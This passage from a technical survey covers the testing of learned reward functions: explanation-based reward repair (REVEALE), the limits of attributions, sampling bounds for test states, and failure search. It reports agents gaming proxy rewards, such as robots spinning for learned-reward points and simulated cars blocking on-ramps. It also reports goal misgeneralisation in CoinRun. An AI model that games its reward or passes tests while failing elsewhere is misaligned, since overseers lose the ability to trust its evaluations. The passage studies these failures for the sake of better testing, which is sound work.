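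In the dog example, suppose the only weights consistent with the data sum to −20, with each between −20 and 0. The tester rejects (−20, 0), and the algorithm offers (−8, −12) instead. The tester prefers it because it is closer to the intended (−10, −10). The algorithm then discards every candidate that is closer, by straight-line distance, to the rejected attribution than to the preferred one. The midpoint is (−14, −6), so it discards those with a human weight below −14, which is 30% of the candidates. If it had offered (0, −20), the two attributions would have been equally far from the intended one, and the tester could have asked for another alternative.

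Suppose the next candidate is (−12, −8) and the tester approves it. The car now stops for lone dogs, and nobody had to record a drive with one. But the algorithm has recorded (−12, −8) as exactly right, which rules out the intended weights. That does no harm here, because both weights are below −1, the reward for stopping. If the tester instead approved (−19.5, −0.5) because it at least penalizes hitting the dog, the car would still drive over the dog, since a penalty of 0.5 is smaller than the penalty of 1 for stopping. An attribution shows which features count and by how much, but the tester has to work out whether those amounts are enough to change the action.

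### What the propositions guarantee

Mahmud and colleagues prove four propositions about ILV. Under Proposition 1, if the model treats the trajectory rankings as perfectly reliable, ILV gives zero probability to any reward that contradicts them or that the tester would not approve at one or more test states. They call the remaining rewards correct solutions, but one of these can still be misaligned if the tester approves a bad explanation or if the explanations leave something unspecified. The proposition also doesn't show that the loop will end.

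The result also depends on perfect feedback. A single mistaken ranking of two attributions permanently eliminates the intended reward, and contradictory answers can eliminate every reward. If a tester makes independent mistakes in 1% of comparisons, the chance of completing 64 comparisons without a mistake is only 53%.

One exact gradient explanation removes all ambiguity about a linear reward (Proposition 2). The proof is short because the correct gradient is the intended weight vector, so a tester who can provide it has written down the reward and doesn't need the rest of the procedure. Mahmud and colleagues present this as the ideal case and say that exact attributions are hard to collect except in simple domains.

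Even this guarantee depends on how the algorithm compares attributions. For linear rewards, Mahmud and colleagues use cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. The weights (−0.6, −0.6) therefore match the correct explanation, (−10, −10), perfectly. If the data record only that the driver stopped for a human with a dog, these weights fit the data too, because their sum, −1.2, is worse than the −1 for stopping. But a car with these weights drives past a human alone or a dog alone, since −0.6 is better than −1. The tester can avoid the problem by treating stopping as another feature with its own weight, so that any change of scale applies to the whole reward and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

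Proposition 3 covers the more realistic case in which the tester ranks pairs of attributions. Each random pair halves the reward ambiguity on average, so removing x% of it takes

k = log₂(1/(1 − x/100))

pairs. For 99%, k is 6.6, so seven pairs are enough. The proof assumes that the attributions are random vectors, which Mahmud and colleagues say may not hold in practice. The alternatives that ILV offers all come from rewards that fit the same data, so they may be much alike, and the comparison in the dog example removed 30% of the candidates instead of half.

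Removing 99% of the ambiguity can also leave each weight quite uncertain, because ambiguity here is the volume of the region of possible weights. Seven halvings reduce that volume to 1/128 of what it was. But if there are eight weights and the region shrinks evenly, its width in each direction falls only to 128^(−1/8), or 55%, of its original value. This may help explain why the experiments needed many more than seven rankings.

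Even an exact saliency map leaves up to 2^d possible rewards, where d is the number of weights, because it gives each weight's magnitude but not its sign (Proposition 4). Five weights allow 32 combinations of signs, though the trajectory data may rule some out. In the dog example, the magnitudes (10, 10) allow four combinations, but only (−10, −10) sums to −20. Suppose instead that the intended weights are (−10, −5) and the data record only that the driver stopped. Then (−10, +5) fits both the saliency map and the data, and the car earns 5 points for driving at a lone dog. This is worse than ignoring dogs, because the car can earn reward by seeking them out.

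### Results in five small worlds

Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five simulated worlds. In each, the training data did not show something that the agent would need to know later. The rewards were linear in WaterWorld, DogWalk and LavaLand. They were non-linear in AVNav, a route-planning task, and CoinRush, a game of collecting coins and avoiding enemies, so learning them required a four-layer neural network. The baseline learned from trajectory rankings alone, and the other methods added rankings of attributions. The table gives the average reward in new environments over 60 runs, each with a different dataset.

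| World | Gap in the training data | Baseline | Gradient | LIME | Saliency | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | water is always in the same places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | dogs always come with humans | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | lava never appears | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | roads with good mobile reception tend to have bad accident records | −6.20 | −4.41 | −5.07 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
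| CoinRush | coins and enemies have fixed colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

The researchers used 128 trajectories and 64 ranked pairs of explanations for the linear worlds, and 1,024 trajectories and 256 pairs for the others. At those sizes, adding more trajectories of the same kind had stopped helping. When they varied the number of pairs from 2 to 512, accuracy reached its maximum at 64 pairs for the linear worlds and 256 for the others.

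Gradient explanations brought the agent to the optimum, or within 0.01 of it, in all three linear worlds. Saliency maps worked just as well in WaterWorld, where the agent only had to learn whether the surface or the location mattered. In LavaLand and DogWalk it also had to learn whether a feature was good or bad, which a saliency map can't show. In DogWalk, saliency maps made the agent much worse than the baseline, probably because, as in the example above, the feedback forces the dog's weight to be large, and a large weight with the wrong sign does more damage than a small one.

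The averages also don't show some failures. With gradient explanations, the worst result in CoinRush was 17.7, although the average was close to the optimum. In DogWalk, agents trained with ranked gradient or LIME explanations still ran into a human or dog about 11% of the time. Mahmud and colleagues say such an encounter carries a large penalty, which is hard to reconcile with an average reward only 0.01 below the optimum.

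Mahmud and colleagues ran similar experiments with somewhat different settings in an earlier workshop paper. There too, gradient explanations reached the optimum in the linear worlds, and saliency maps did worse than the baseline in DogWalk (−13.5 against −6.10). The results for LIME were less consistent between the two papers. In CoinRush it scored 32.0 with ranked explanations in the workshop paper, slightly below the baseline's 33.3, but it reached the optimum in the later paper.

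The gains over the baseline are large, but the comparison favours REVEALE because its agents received extra information from a source that knew the intended reward, while the baseline received none. A comparison with the same number of answers to a different kind of question would be more informative, but the experiments didn't include one. DogWalk describes a state by its location and by whether it contains a human, a dog, both together or a harmless object. If location counts as one feature, five of the reward questions Brown and colleagues describe would recover all the weights, provided the tester could include states missing from the training data.

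Neither paper reports any human participants. Each attribution method used 64 rankings per run in each of three worlds and 256 in each of two, or about 42,000 judgements over 60 runs. A program with access to the true reward almost certainly supplied them. The experiments therefore show what the algorithm can do with correct feedback, but not whether people can give that feedback.

They also don't show whether critical states work better than random ones, because the researchers never compared the two. In the linear worlds, gradient explanations are the same in every state, so they could not have shown a difference.

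### When the reward is not linear

For neural networks, Mahmud and colleagues replace the strict constraints with a penalty. They train the network to minimise

L = L_D + λL_E,

where L_D is large if the network ranks trajectories wrongly, L_E is large if its attributions disagree with the tester's feedback, and λ sets the balance between them. For each pair of attributions that the tester ranked, L_E includes

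−log[e^(−αD₁) / (e^(−αD₁) + e^(−αD₂))],

where D₁ is the distance from the network's attribution to the preferred one, D₂ is the distance to the other, and α sets how sharply the penalty responds to the difference. A mistaken answer now pulls the reward in the wrong direction but no longer eliminates the right one.

A harder problem is that a feature's effect can depend on which other features are present. The table below shows four reward functions for continuing to drive, all of which equal −20 when a human and a dog are in the road. The attributions are for that situation. The LIME column assumes that LIME samples all four combinations of the features and weights them equally.

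| Reward for driving on | Gradient | LIME | Reward with a dog alone | Action with a dog alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 for a human, −10 for a dog | (−10, −10) | (−10, −10) | −10 | stop |
| −20 for a human, 0 for a dog | (−20, 0) | (−20, 0) | 0 | drive on |
| −20 only for both together | (−20, −20) | (−10, −10) | 0 | drive on |
| −20 for either or both | (0, 0) | (−10, −10) | −20 | stop |

The car that penalises only a human and dog together would run over either one alone, but it passes because its value of −20 is correct and LIME gives it the same attribution as the intended reward. LIME does look up the reward for a lone dog while computing the explanation, but it averages that reward with the others, so the error doesn't show. With the gradient, the tester makes the opposite mistake and fails the car in the last row, which is safe. Removing only the dog or only the human leaves that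 car's penalty at −20, so the gradient is zero for both features.

DogWalk avoids this by treating "human and dog together" as a separate feature. The dangerous reward then has the attribution (0, 0, −20) for human, dog and both together, which is easy to recognise. But somebody has to think of that combination in advance, and thirty yes-or-no features can form 435 pairs.

### Whether people can spot errors in attributions

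Research on image classifiers gives more reason for caution. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on irrelevant signals. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could estimate age from the tag. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background. They then compared explanations of these faulty networks with explanations of normal ones.

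Attributions could reveal visible signals such as the tag when the signal was known in advance and present in the image, but they did less well with the blur. On images without the signal, none of the tested methods could conclusively tell faulty networks from normal ones. Attributions also gave false alarms, highlighting the signal in networks that didn't rely on it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned one group about possible irrelevant signals but not the other. None of the explanations helped the unwarned group detect the problem. Only one method helped the warned group, and only when the signals were visible. That method measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names in advance.

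A tester who sees "human −20, dog 0" has an easier task than these participants, because the list already names the feature to worry about. An attribution for a camera image covers thousands of pixels and has no such list. The image results also cast doubt on the hope that explanations of familiar situations will expose errors in unfamiliar ones. They do for a linear reward, because the dog's weight is visible even on an empty road. For a neural network, the error may be visible only in a state that contains the suspicious feature, so the tester may have to suspect that feature beforehand.

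### Checking an explanation by changing the state

A tester can check an attribution by removing a feature and computing the reward again. LIME gives (−10, −10) for three of the cars in the table, which implies that removing the human should raise the reward from −20 to −10. This happens only for the car with the intended reward. The reward rises to 0 for the car that penalises a human and dog together, and stays at −20 for the car that penalises either or both, so the explanations for those two cars are inaccurate. But removing the human leaves a lone dog, so the check requires evaluating the reward in the situation that was missing from the training data.

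This is a further reason to doubt the objection by Mahmud and colleagues that the tests of Brown and colleagues cannot cover novel situations. If the reward is linear, the gradient explanation is the same list of numbers the agent gives when asked about its weights, so both methods cover the same situations. If the reward is non-linear, asking the agent directly about a lone dog gets a reliable answer, while an attribution may mislead.

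With REVEALE, a tester can notice an error without first imagining the situation in which it matters, and needs no written reward or model of how actions lead to states. But attributions don't show how large a weight has to be, while Brown and colleagues' inequalities do. A sensible tester would use both methods, looking at attributions to find suspicious features and then asking about states in which those features appear on their own.

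### Later work on explanation and repair

*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) presents REVEALE again as a case study and reports no new experiments. It proposes a broader framework in which a critic, either a person or a program, judges both the agent's behaviour and its explanations. A sample explanation for a dog accompanied by a human lists a reward of −0.1, with attributions of 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for dogs, 0.5 for both together and 0.1 for objects.

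The sample leaves much for the tester to interpret. The four attributions are positive and sum to 1, although the reward is negative, so they look like shares of influence and don't show whether dogs raise or lower the reward. The tester must also decide whether 0.15 is too low. Mahmud and colleagues plan to develop explanations in ordinary language, which they expect to be easier to understand. They also plan to develop guarantees that allow for mistakes by the critic.

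*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since generated plain-language explanations for reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Its explainer compares a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and describes behaviours that might explain the difference, such as breaking a solution into steps. To check each explanation, another language model adds the behaviour to the low-scoring answer and removes it from the high-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers use the results to train the explainer to pass this test more often.

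Even after this training, no version of the explainer had more than 48% of its explanations pass in both directions. The version that reached 48% predicted which answer the reward model preferred 92% of the time. An explanation can therefore fit a reward model's choice without identifying what caused it. Some failures may also come from the rewriting, since it is hard to change only one behaviour in a text.

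He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair the reward models. They identified superficial behaviours that seemed to raise scores, such as padding an answer with repetition. They added these behaviours to the worse answer in existing pairs and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better one. On a separate benchmark of ways to trick reward models, one model's score rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the explanations added only 2.5 points. They added 3.1 points for a second model and 0.4 for a third.

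*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) traces an unsatisfactory answer to a small set of training comparisons that make the reward model score it highly. When the reward is linear, the method looks for comparisons whose feature differences have a weighted average close to the features of the bad answer. Unlike an attribution, which identifies a suspect feature, this method shows developers which data to inspect.

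The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* looks for gaps before anyone has seen an error. If a person pays attention to a feature, such as keeping a cup upright, its value should vary little between demonstrations. The robot asks about features that vary more than expected. A feature that never changes in the data, such as lava in LavaLand, has no variance, so it would look well specified by this measure.

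Twelve people tested this kind of request with a real robot arm carrying a mug. The researchers always gave the robot the correct feature to name, so the study tested the explanation but not the algorithm that chooses the feature. Normalised reward rose by 0.021 on average after an explanation. It fell by 0.016 when participants had instead watched the robot perform the task, and by 0.018 when they had no guidance. Participants who watched the robot often misidentified the feature that needed attention, which supports naming it directly.

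However, the improvement depended on how the algorithm used the new demonstrations. After an explanation, the algorithm gave more weight to the named feature when learning from them. Without this adjustment, reward fell by 0.017 even in the explanation group. When the adjustment was applied to all three groups, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. The explanation may help mainly because it gives the algorithm information about what the person was paying attention to.

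### Why a repaired reward needs new test states

ILV stops when the tester approves every explanation in the test set. By then, the algorithm has already used the tester's answers in those states to choose the reward. Passing therefore shows that the repaired reward fits the feedback, but it is not independent evidence that the reward is right in other states.

Suppose a neural network has the wrong reward in 10% of states, and a tester who recognises every error checks 20 states at random. The chance that all 20 look right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the first round is a reasonable test. The tester then corrects any wrong rewards, and the algorithm adjusts the network until all 20 states pass. If this fixes only those states, nearly 10% of the others could still be wrong, but retesting the same 20 would always give a pass. Testing 20 new random states would again leave only about a 12% chance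 of missing the problem.

Reusing the same states does less harm if the reward is linear in the listed features, because a weight that is correct in one state is correct in all of them. But the reward may not be linear in those features, and the tester's feedback may be wrong. Asking about the same states again can't reveal either problem. A tester who wrongly approved (−19.5, −0.5) will probably approve it again.

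A tester can deal with this by dividing the states into two groups before starting, one for repair and one for a single final test. If the reward fails that test and the tester uses the failures to repair it, they need another unused group. Changing the type of question also helps, for example by asking for the reward in altered scenes, because new states with the same kind of attribution can hide the same errors. Mahmud and colleagues similarly measured performance in environments with states that appeared in neither the training data nor the test set, so the gains they report don't come from grading the agent on its own corrections. They could do this because they had the true reward, which a tester outside a simulation usually lacks.

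## What a passed test leaves unchecked

Passing a test on fresh states gives direct evidence only about those states. Whether the result applies to other states depends on how the tester chose the sample and on what changes between the test and everyday use. The action-gap test is the easiest to analyse because it covers every state above a known threshold.

### How much an agent can lose after passing an action-gap test

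If an agent passes the test and always takes the same action in a given state, that action is optimal under the intended reward wherever the action gap exceeds the threshold t. The agent may do anything in the remaining states. The limit on its total loss below is calculated from the definitions, not taken from the papers on critical states.

The loss from a single action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the reward an agent gives up by taking action a once and acting perfectly afterwards. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, relates these single losses to the total:

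V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …], where ℓᵢ = V*(sᵢ) − Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ)

and the agent follows π. To see why this holds, replace each Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ) by the reward at step i plus γ times the expected V* of the next state. Every V* after the first then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. What remains is V*(s₀) minus the rewards that the agent collects.

The action gap is the average of the single losses over all |A| actions. None of these losses is negative, so no single one can be more than |A| times the average. In a state with a gap of at most t, even the worst action therefore costs at most |A|t. In the tested states the agent loses nothing. Adding up the discounted losses gives

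V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) ≤ |A|t/(1 − γ).

With four actions, t = 0.2 and γ = 0.95, the limit is 4 × 0.2/0.05 = 16. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, values lie between −20 and 20, so an agent that passes can still lose 40% of the range. An agent can reach this limit. Suppose it stays in one state, where three of its actions earn 0.5 per step and the fourth earns −0.3. The action gap is exactly 0.2, so the tester skips the state, and an agent that always takes the fourth action loses 0.8/0.05 = 16.

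The limit gets weaker as the number of actions grows. With ten actions and the same threshold, the limit is 40, the entire range, so passing guarantees nothing. To limit the loss to 1 with four actions, the tester would need t = 0.0125, and a threshold that low may select nearly every state where the choice of action makes any difference.

A threshold on single losses also ignores repetition, as the robot that waits forever next to the goal showed. Each of its waits costs only 1.5 points, but together they cost 1.5/(1 − 0.99) = 150. Similarly, a loss of 1 repeated 100 times adds up to 100 without discounting, and to about 63 with γ = 0.99. Either total outweighs the 49 points that the island robot loses by stepping into water once. (With γ = 0.95 the repeated loss could never exceed 20, and the water would matter more.)

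The calculation assumes that the tester checked every state above the threshold, including those missing from the training data. If the tester missed even one, the loss there can be far more than |A|t per visit. The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't act at random.

### Random states and hand-picked states

A tester who can't compute the gap in every state can draw states at random from those the agent meets. If the agent is wrong in a fraction p of those states, the chance that n independent draws all miss the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ.

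| Share of cases with the fault | Chance that 50 random states reveal it | Random states needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | about 30,000 |

For rare faults, the number in the last column is close to 3/p. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car maker for whom one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test its car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth deploying. By the 3/p rule, 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without an accident.

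The draws have to be independent. If a tester takes 299 consecutive frames from one drive, all the frames may show the same empty road.

There is no comparable calculation for hand-picked states, because nobody knows the chance that a deliberately chosen state will reveal an unknown fault. If the car fails only at night and the tester thinks only of daytime situations, 5,000 questions will miss the fault just as 50 would. But a well-chosen state can reveal a fault with far fewer questions than random sampling. If the car fails only when it meets a dog on its own, which happens once in 10,000 encounters, a tester who thinks of that situation needs one question to find the fault, while a tester who draws at random needs about 30,000. Random sampling doesn't rely on the tester's knowledge of the task, as hand-picking does, but it is too slow for rare faults.

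### When use differs from the test

The sampling guarantee applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the states. Suppose a test on suburban roads shows that a car is wrong in less than 1% of cases. If the owner then drives it in a city, where the situations that trigger the fault are 20 times as common, it could be wrong in up to 20% of cases. To keep the limit at 1% in the city, the tester would have had to show a fault rate below 0.05% in the suburbs, which takes about 6,000 draws. No number of suburban draws can test a situation that never occurs in the suburbs.

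Mahmud and colleagues consider it infeasible to foresee every novel state and build a dataset that covers them all. Huang and colleagues rely on supervision instead. They say the user should take control immediately in any critical state that the robot never displayed as critical, which they describe as a state the user forgot about when approving the robot. This safeguard works only if someone is watching and recognises the danger in time.

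A reward can also be wrong between the tested states. Suppose x is the share of the lane that a dog blocks, the intended reward for driving on is −10x, and stopping always scores −1. The learned reward for driving on is −10x + 6 sin(2πx).

| Share of the lane blocked | Driving on, intended reward | Driving on, learned reward | Best action, intended | Best action, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | drive on | drive on |
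| 0.25 | −2.5 | 3.5 | stop | drive on |
| 0.5 | −5 | −5 | stop | stop |
| 0.75 | −7.5 | −13.5 | stop | stop |
| 1 | −10 | −10 | stop | stop |

A tester who checks the lane when it is empty, half blocked and fully blocked finds perfect agreement. But when the dog blocks a quarter of the lane, the car drives on, and the learned reward function scores this higher than driving on an empty road.

If the reward were linear, two of those three answers would have been enough to check it. Without linearity, the tester needs some other assumption, such as a limit on how fast the error can change. In this example, the error changes by at most about 38 points per unit of x. To be sure that it never exceeds 0.5, the tester would have to check 39 evenly spaced values of x. An equally fine grid over three features has 39³ = 59,319 states.

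### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can behave badly in a changed environment even if its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. They call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

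Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, training an agent on 100,000 levels and testing it on 50,000 new ones with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels. A simple program that ignored the coin and moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid obstacles, rather than to seek the coin. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it. Two of the five researchers work at a company, Aligned AI, and the paper promotes a proprietary method, but these figures are for the ordinary agent.

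A tester who inspected only the reward function would have found nothing wrong with it. Testing the agent's behaviour in more levels of the original kind wouldn't have helped either, since an agent that runs to the end of those levels also gets the coin. One level with the coin in the middle would probably have revealed the problem, but the tester would have had to think of moving the coin.

More varied training can prevent the failure if it varies the right thing. The levels already differed in layout and obstacles, but this made no difference to the agent's goal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But in a maze, an agent that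 had to find a piece of cheese kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

The CoinRun agent also complicates tests based on an agent's own value estimates. Its actor picks the actions and its critic estimates values, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different wrong goals. The actor simply moved right, while the critic's estimates depended on a particular location. If a tester uses the critic to choose critical states, as policy summaries do, those states may reflect a goal that the agent doesn't act on.

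### Training towards the errors

A learned reward can pass a test and then become dangerous because an agent trains on it. Suppose a world has 10,000 states, all equally common in the test. The learned reward is correct in all but one of them, where it gives 10 instead of −1, and no other state scores more than 1. The average error is only 0.0011, and a test of 299 random states will miss the faulty one 97% of the time. But if the agent can reach that state and stay there, training will teach it to spend most of its time there, even though the state made up only 0.01% of the test.

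An example like this exists for any average error above zero, because making the faulty state rarer lowers the average without changing what the agent does. A low enough average error does guarantee a small loss in a fixed, finite world, but with 10,000 equally common states and γ = 0.95, it would have to be below 0.0000025 to guarantee a loss of at most 1.

Experiments show the same pattern. In one task that Tien and colleagues studied, a robot arm has to reach a target. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly, and it scored an arm that only folded up below one that reached the target. After training on this reward, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. It succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 82.7% for a robot trained on the true reward. The learned reward gave the spinning robot a score of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, so training had succeeded in finding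 behaviour that the learned reward scored highly. That behaviour was outside the range of the data, where the learned reward was badly wrong.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) connects this kind of failure to how far an agent moves from familiar states. It starts with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a proxy reward that correlates with the intended reward in the states this policy visits. In a traffic simulator, for example, the intended reward is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed, and the two correlate in normal traffic. Self-driving cars trained on the proxy learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still.

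Their theorem gives a lower limit on how much the trained policy π improves on the base policy π₀:

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)]/σ ≥ (1/r) × {[J(π, R′) − J(π₀, R′)]/σ′ − √((1 − r²)χ²)}.

Here J is the average discounted reward per step, R is the intended reward and R′ is the proxy. Under the base policy, σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of R and R′, and r is their correlation. The last term uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², to measure how much the states and actions of the two policies differ. χ² is 1 less than the average, under π, of the ratio of how often π visits a state-action pair to how often π₀ does.

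Suppose r = 0.9, and the base policy spends 1% of its time in some group of states. If the trained agent spends 10% of its time there and otherwise behaves as before, χ² is about 0.8. The theorem then guarantees an improvement if the proxy rises by more than 0.39 standard deviations. If the agent spends half its time there, χ² is about 24, and the proxy must rise by more than 2.15 standard deviations. If the base policy never visits those states, the theorem doesn't apply. A correlation measured before training can therefore support a conclusion about the trained agent only if the agent stays close enough to the base policy.

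This suggests penalising the agent during training for moving away from the base policy's states. Laidlaw and colleagues compared agents trained with and without this penalty. The table gives the median intended reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose control.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with a χ² penalty | Trained on the intended reward |
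|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, training on the proxy alone did worse than not training, while training with the penalty did better. However, the researchers report the penalty strength that scored best on the intended reward in each task, and a tester usually can't compute that reward. The penalty can also rule out good behaviour that differs from the base policy. In the pandemic task, the agent trained with the penalty gained about 1 point over the base policy, while one trained on the intended reward gained almost 10.

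The penalty has to apply to the states the agent reaches. In the glucose task, an agent gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalising only differences in the choice of action gave −74.8, slightly worse than the base policy. A tester who compares two agents' actions state by state could also wrongly judge them nearly identical.

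### Combining critical and random states

The simplest remedy for a test made up only of critical states is to add random ones. A tester might use 50 critical states to look for rare faults they have thought of, and 299 random states to look for common faults that nobody anticipated. The random states require 299 more judgements, most of them about ordinary situations, which would take about five hours at a minute each.

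The tester shouldn't simply pool the results. If the car fails on five critical states and no random ones, 5 out of 349 says little about how often it will fail on the road, because the tester chose the critical states for being unusual. Importance weighting makes it possible to combine the two. The tester draws dangerous situations more often than they occur and then gives each result a weight,

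weight = (probability in ordinary use)/(probability in the test).

Suppose lone dogs make up 0.01% of encounters but 10% of the test, so each test state with a lone dog has a weight of 0.001. If 30 of 300 test states show a lone dog and the car fails in all 30 but in no others, the estimated failure rate is 30 × 0.001/300 = 0.01%, which is correct. Uesato and colleagues use this weighting, and the estimate is unbiased as long as every state in which the agent might fail has some chance of selection. The tester also has to know how common each situation is in ordinary use.

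Drawing half of the test states from the ordinary distribution gives every state a chance of being tested. It also limits the harm from choosing the critical states badly. In the worst case, where all the critical states are useless, the tester needs about 598 draws instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of cases.

### Searching for failures

Instead of relying on a person to think of dangerous situations, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict them. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learns from the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. The search then works as follows:

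1. Draw a number of starting conditions from the ordinary distribution.
2. Pick the one that the network rates most likely to cause a failure.
3. Run the agent from there, and repeat until it fails.

The researchers tested this on a simulated car, which fails if it hits a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which fails if it falls over. They trained five agents for each task. The first two rows give the median number of runs before a failure. The other two rows give the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three.

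| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Finding a failure by guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Estimating the failure rate by random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimating the failure rate by guided search | 750 | 15,000 |

The humanoid had trained for 300,000 runs, and a tester who ran that many random tests would still have had a more than 5% chance of seeing no failures. In another experiment, 36 of 50 humanoid agents never failed during random testing, which left no basis for choosing among them, but guided search quickly exposed the weak ones.

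Training the predictor took 5 minutes for the car and 70 minutes for the humanoid, much less than the time it saved. The method's assumptions are a more important limitation. The final agent has to fail in ways that resemble the failures of its earlier versions. If the predictor wrongly rates some situation as safe, the estimated failure rate is likely to be too low. As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing. The search also covers only situations from the agent's training distribution, so it wouldn't have moved the coin in CoinRun.

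The method is harder to apply to a learned reward, because a program can detect a crash or a fall but not a reward that differs from what a person wants. A crash detector would not flag a car that drives smoothly around a dog when it should have stopped. People would have to label failures for the search, and the predictor needs many examples. The method suits cases where a program can easily recognise at least some consequences of a wrong reward.

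### Retesting after each round of training

Training changes which states an agent visits, so a tester should repeat the test after each round of training, using a fresh sample of states from the newly trained agent's behaviour. Ten rounds of 299 states require 2,990 judgements.

Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose engineers keep modifying an agent until a version passes, and the first ten versions are all wrong in 1% of cases. If each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To bring that chance below 5%, the tester needs about 528 random states per round, or 5,280 over ten rounds.

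An agent can pass a retest on every state in which it failed before and still fail in others. Uesato and colleagues replayed the situations that had caused failures during training, and this often found new failures much faster than random testing. But one of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle all of its old failures and still failed elsewhere, so the replay found nothing for that agent. For the cars, fewer than 20 of the old situations could occur in ordinary driving, and none of them caused a failure in the final agents. Old failures are worth keeping as a quick check, but passing them is only weak evidence that the agent will not fail in new situations.

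### Sampling requirements instead of states

A random sample of states gives rare situations little weight, even if they matter a lot. *Alignment via Generalization* instead samples at random from its population of requirements. One requirement might limit the average error in ordinary driving, and another might limit collisions in hazardous situations. Hazards can then make up a large part of the test even if they are rare on the road, and good performance in ordinary driving can't compensate for failing to avoid them.

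The paper proves how many requirements a tester has to draw. Suppose errors range from 0 to 1, and a violation counts as serious if the average error exceeds its limit by more than m. The tester draws

2 ln(1/δ)/ε requirements, with ln 2/(2m²) examples of each,

rounding both numbers up, and accepts the agent only if it passes every requirement in the sample. If the agent seriously violates more than a share ε of all the requirements, it passes with a probability of at most δ. For ε = 1%, δ = 5% and m = 0.1, this takes 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in total.

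The test needs 600 requirements, about twice the 299 states in the earlier calculation, because 35 examples per requirement reveal a serious violation only about half the time. With more examples per requirement, it would need fewer requirements. The theorem limits false passes but not false failures. An agent that only just meets a requirement can fail it by chance, and one that only just meets all 600 will almost certainly fail at least one.

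Estimating how badly an agent violates the requirements on average takes more requirements than checking that it passes them all. The number needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error in the estimate, so halving the error takes four times as many. The paper proves that no method can avoid this in general.

These results hold only for an agent that the engineers finished before the tester drew the requirements, so the tester must draw new requirements after each round of improvement. The paper also gives a training method that, under strong assumptions, produces an agent that satisfies every requirement used in training. It leaves open whether such an agent will also satisfy requirements that weren't used in training.

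The guarantee also depends on where the requirements come from. Hundreds of nearly identical requirements can leave an important aspect of the task untested. The paper suggests that an AI system could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but warns that this system might share blind spots with the agent under test. A system that learned from the same drives as the car might never propose a requirement about dogs without owners, and the car would then pass no matter how many requirements the tester drew.

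## Testing the reward models of language models and software agents

Most of the experiments so far used grid worlds, driving simulators or simulated robots. Developers also use learned rewards to train language models, the networks behind chatbots and many software agents. The learned reward is then usually a reward model, another large network that developers fit to pairs of responses using the same preference formula as for trajectories.

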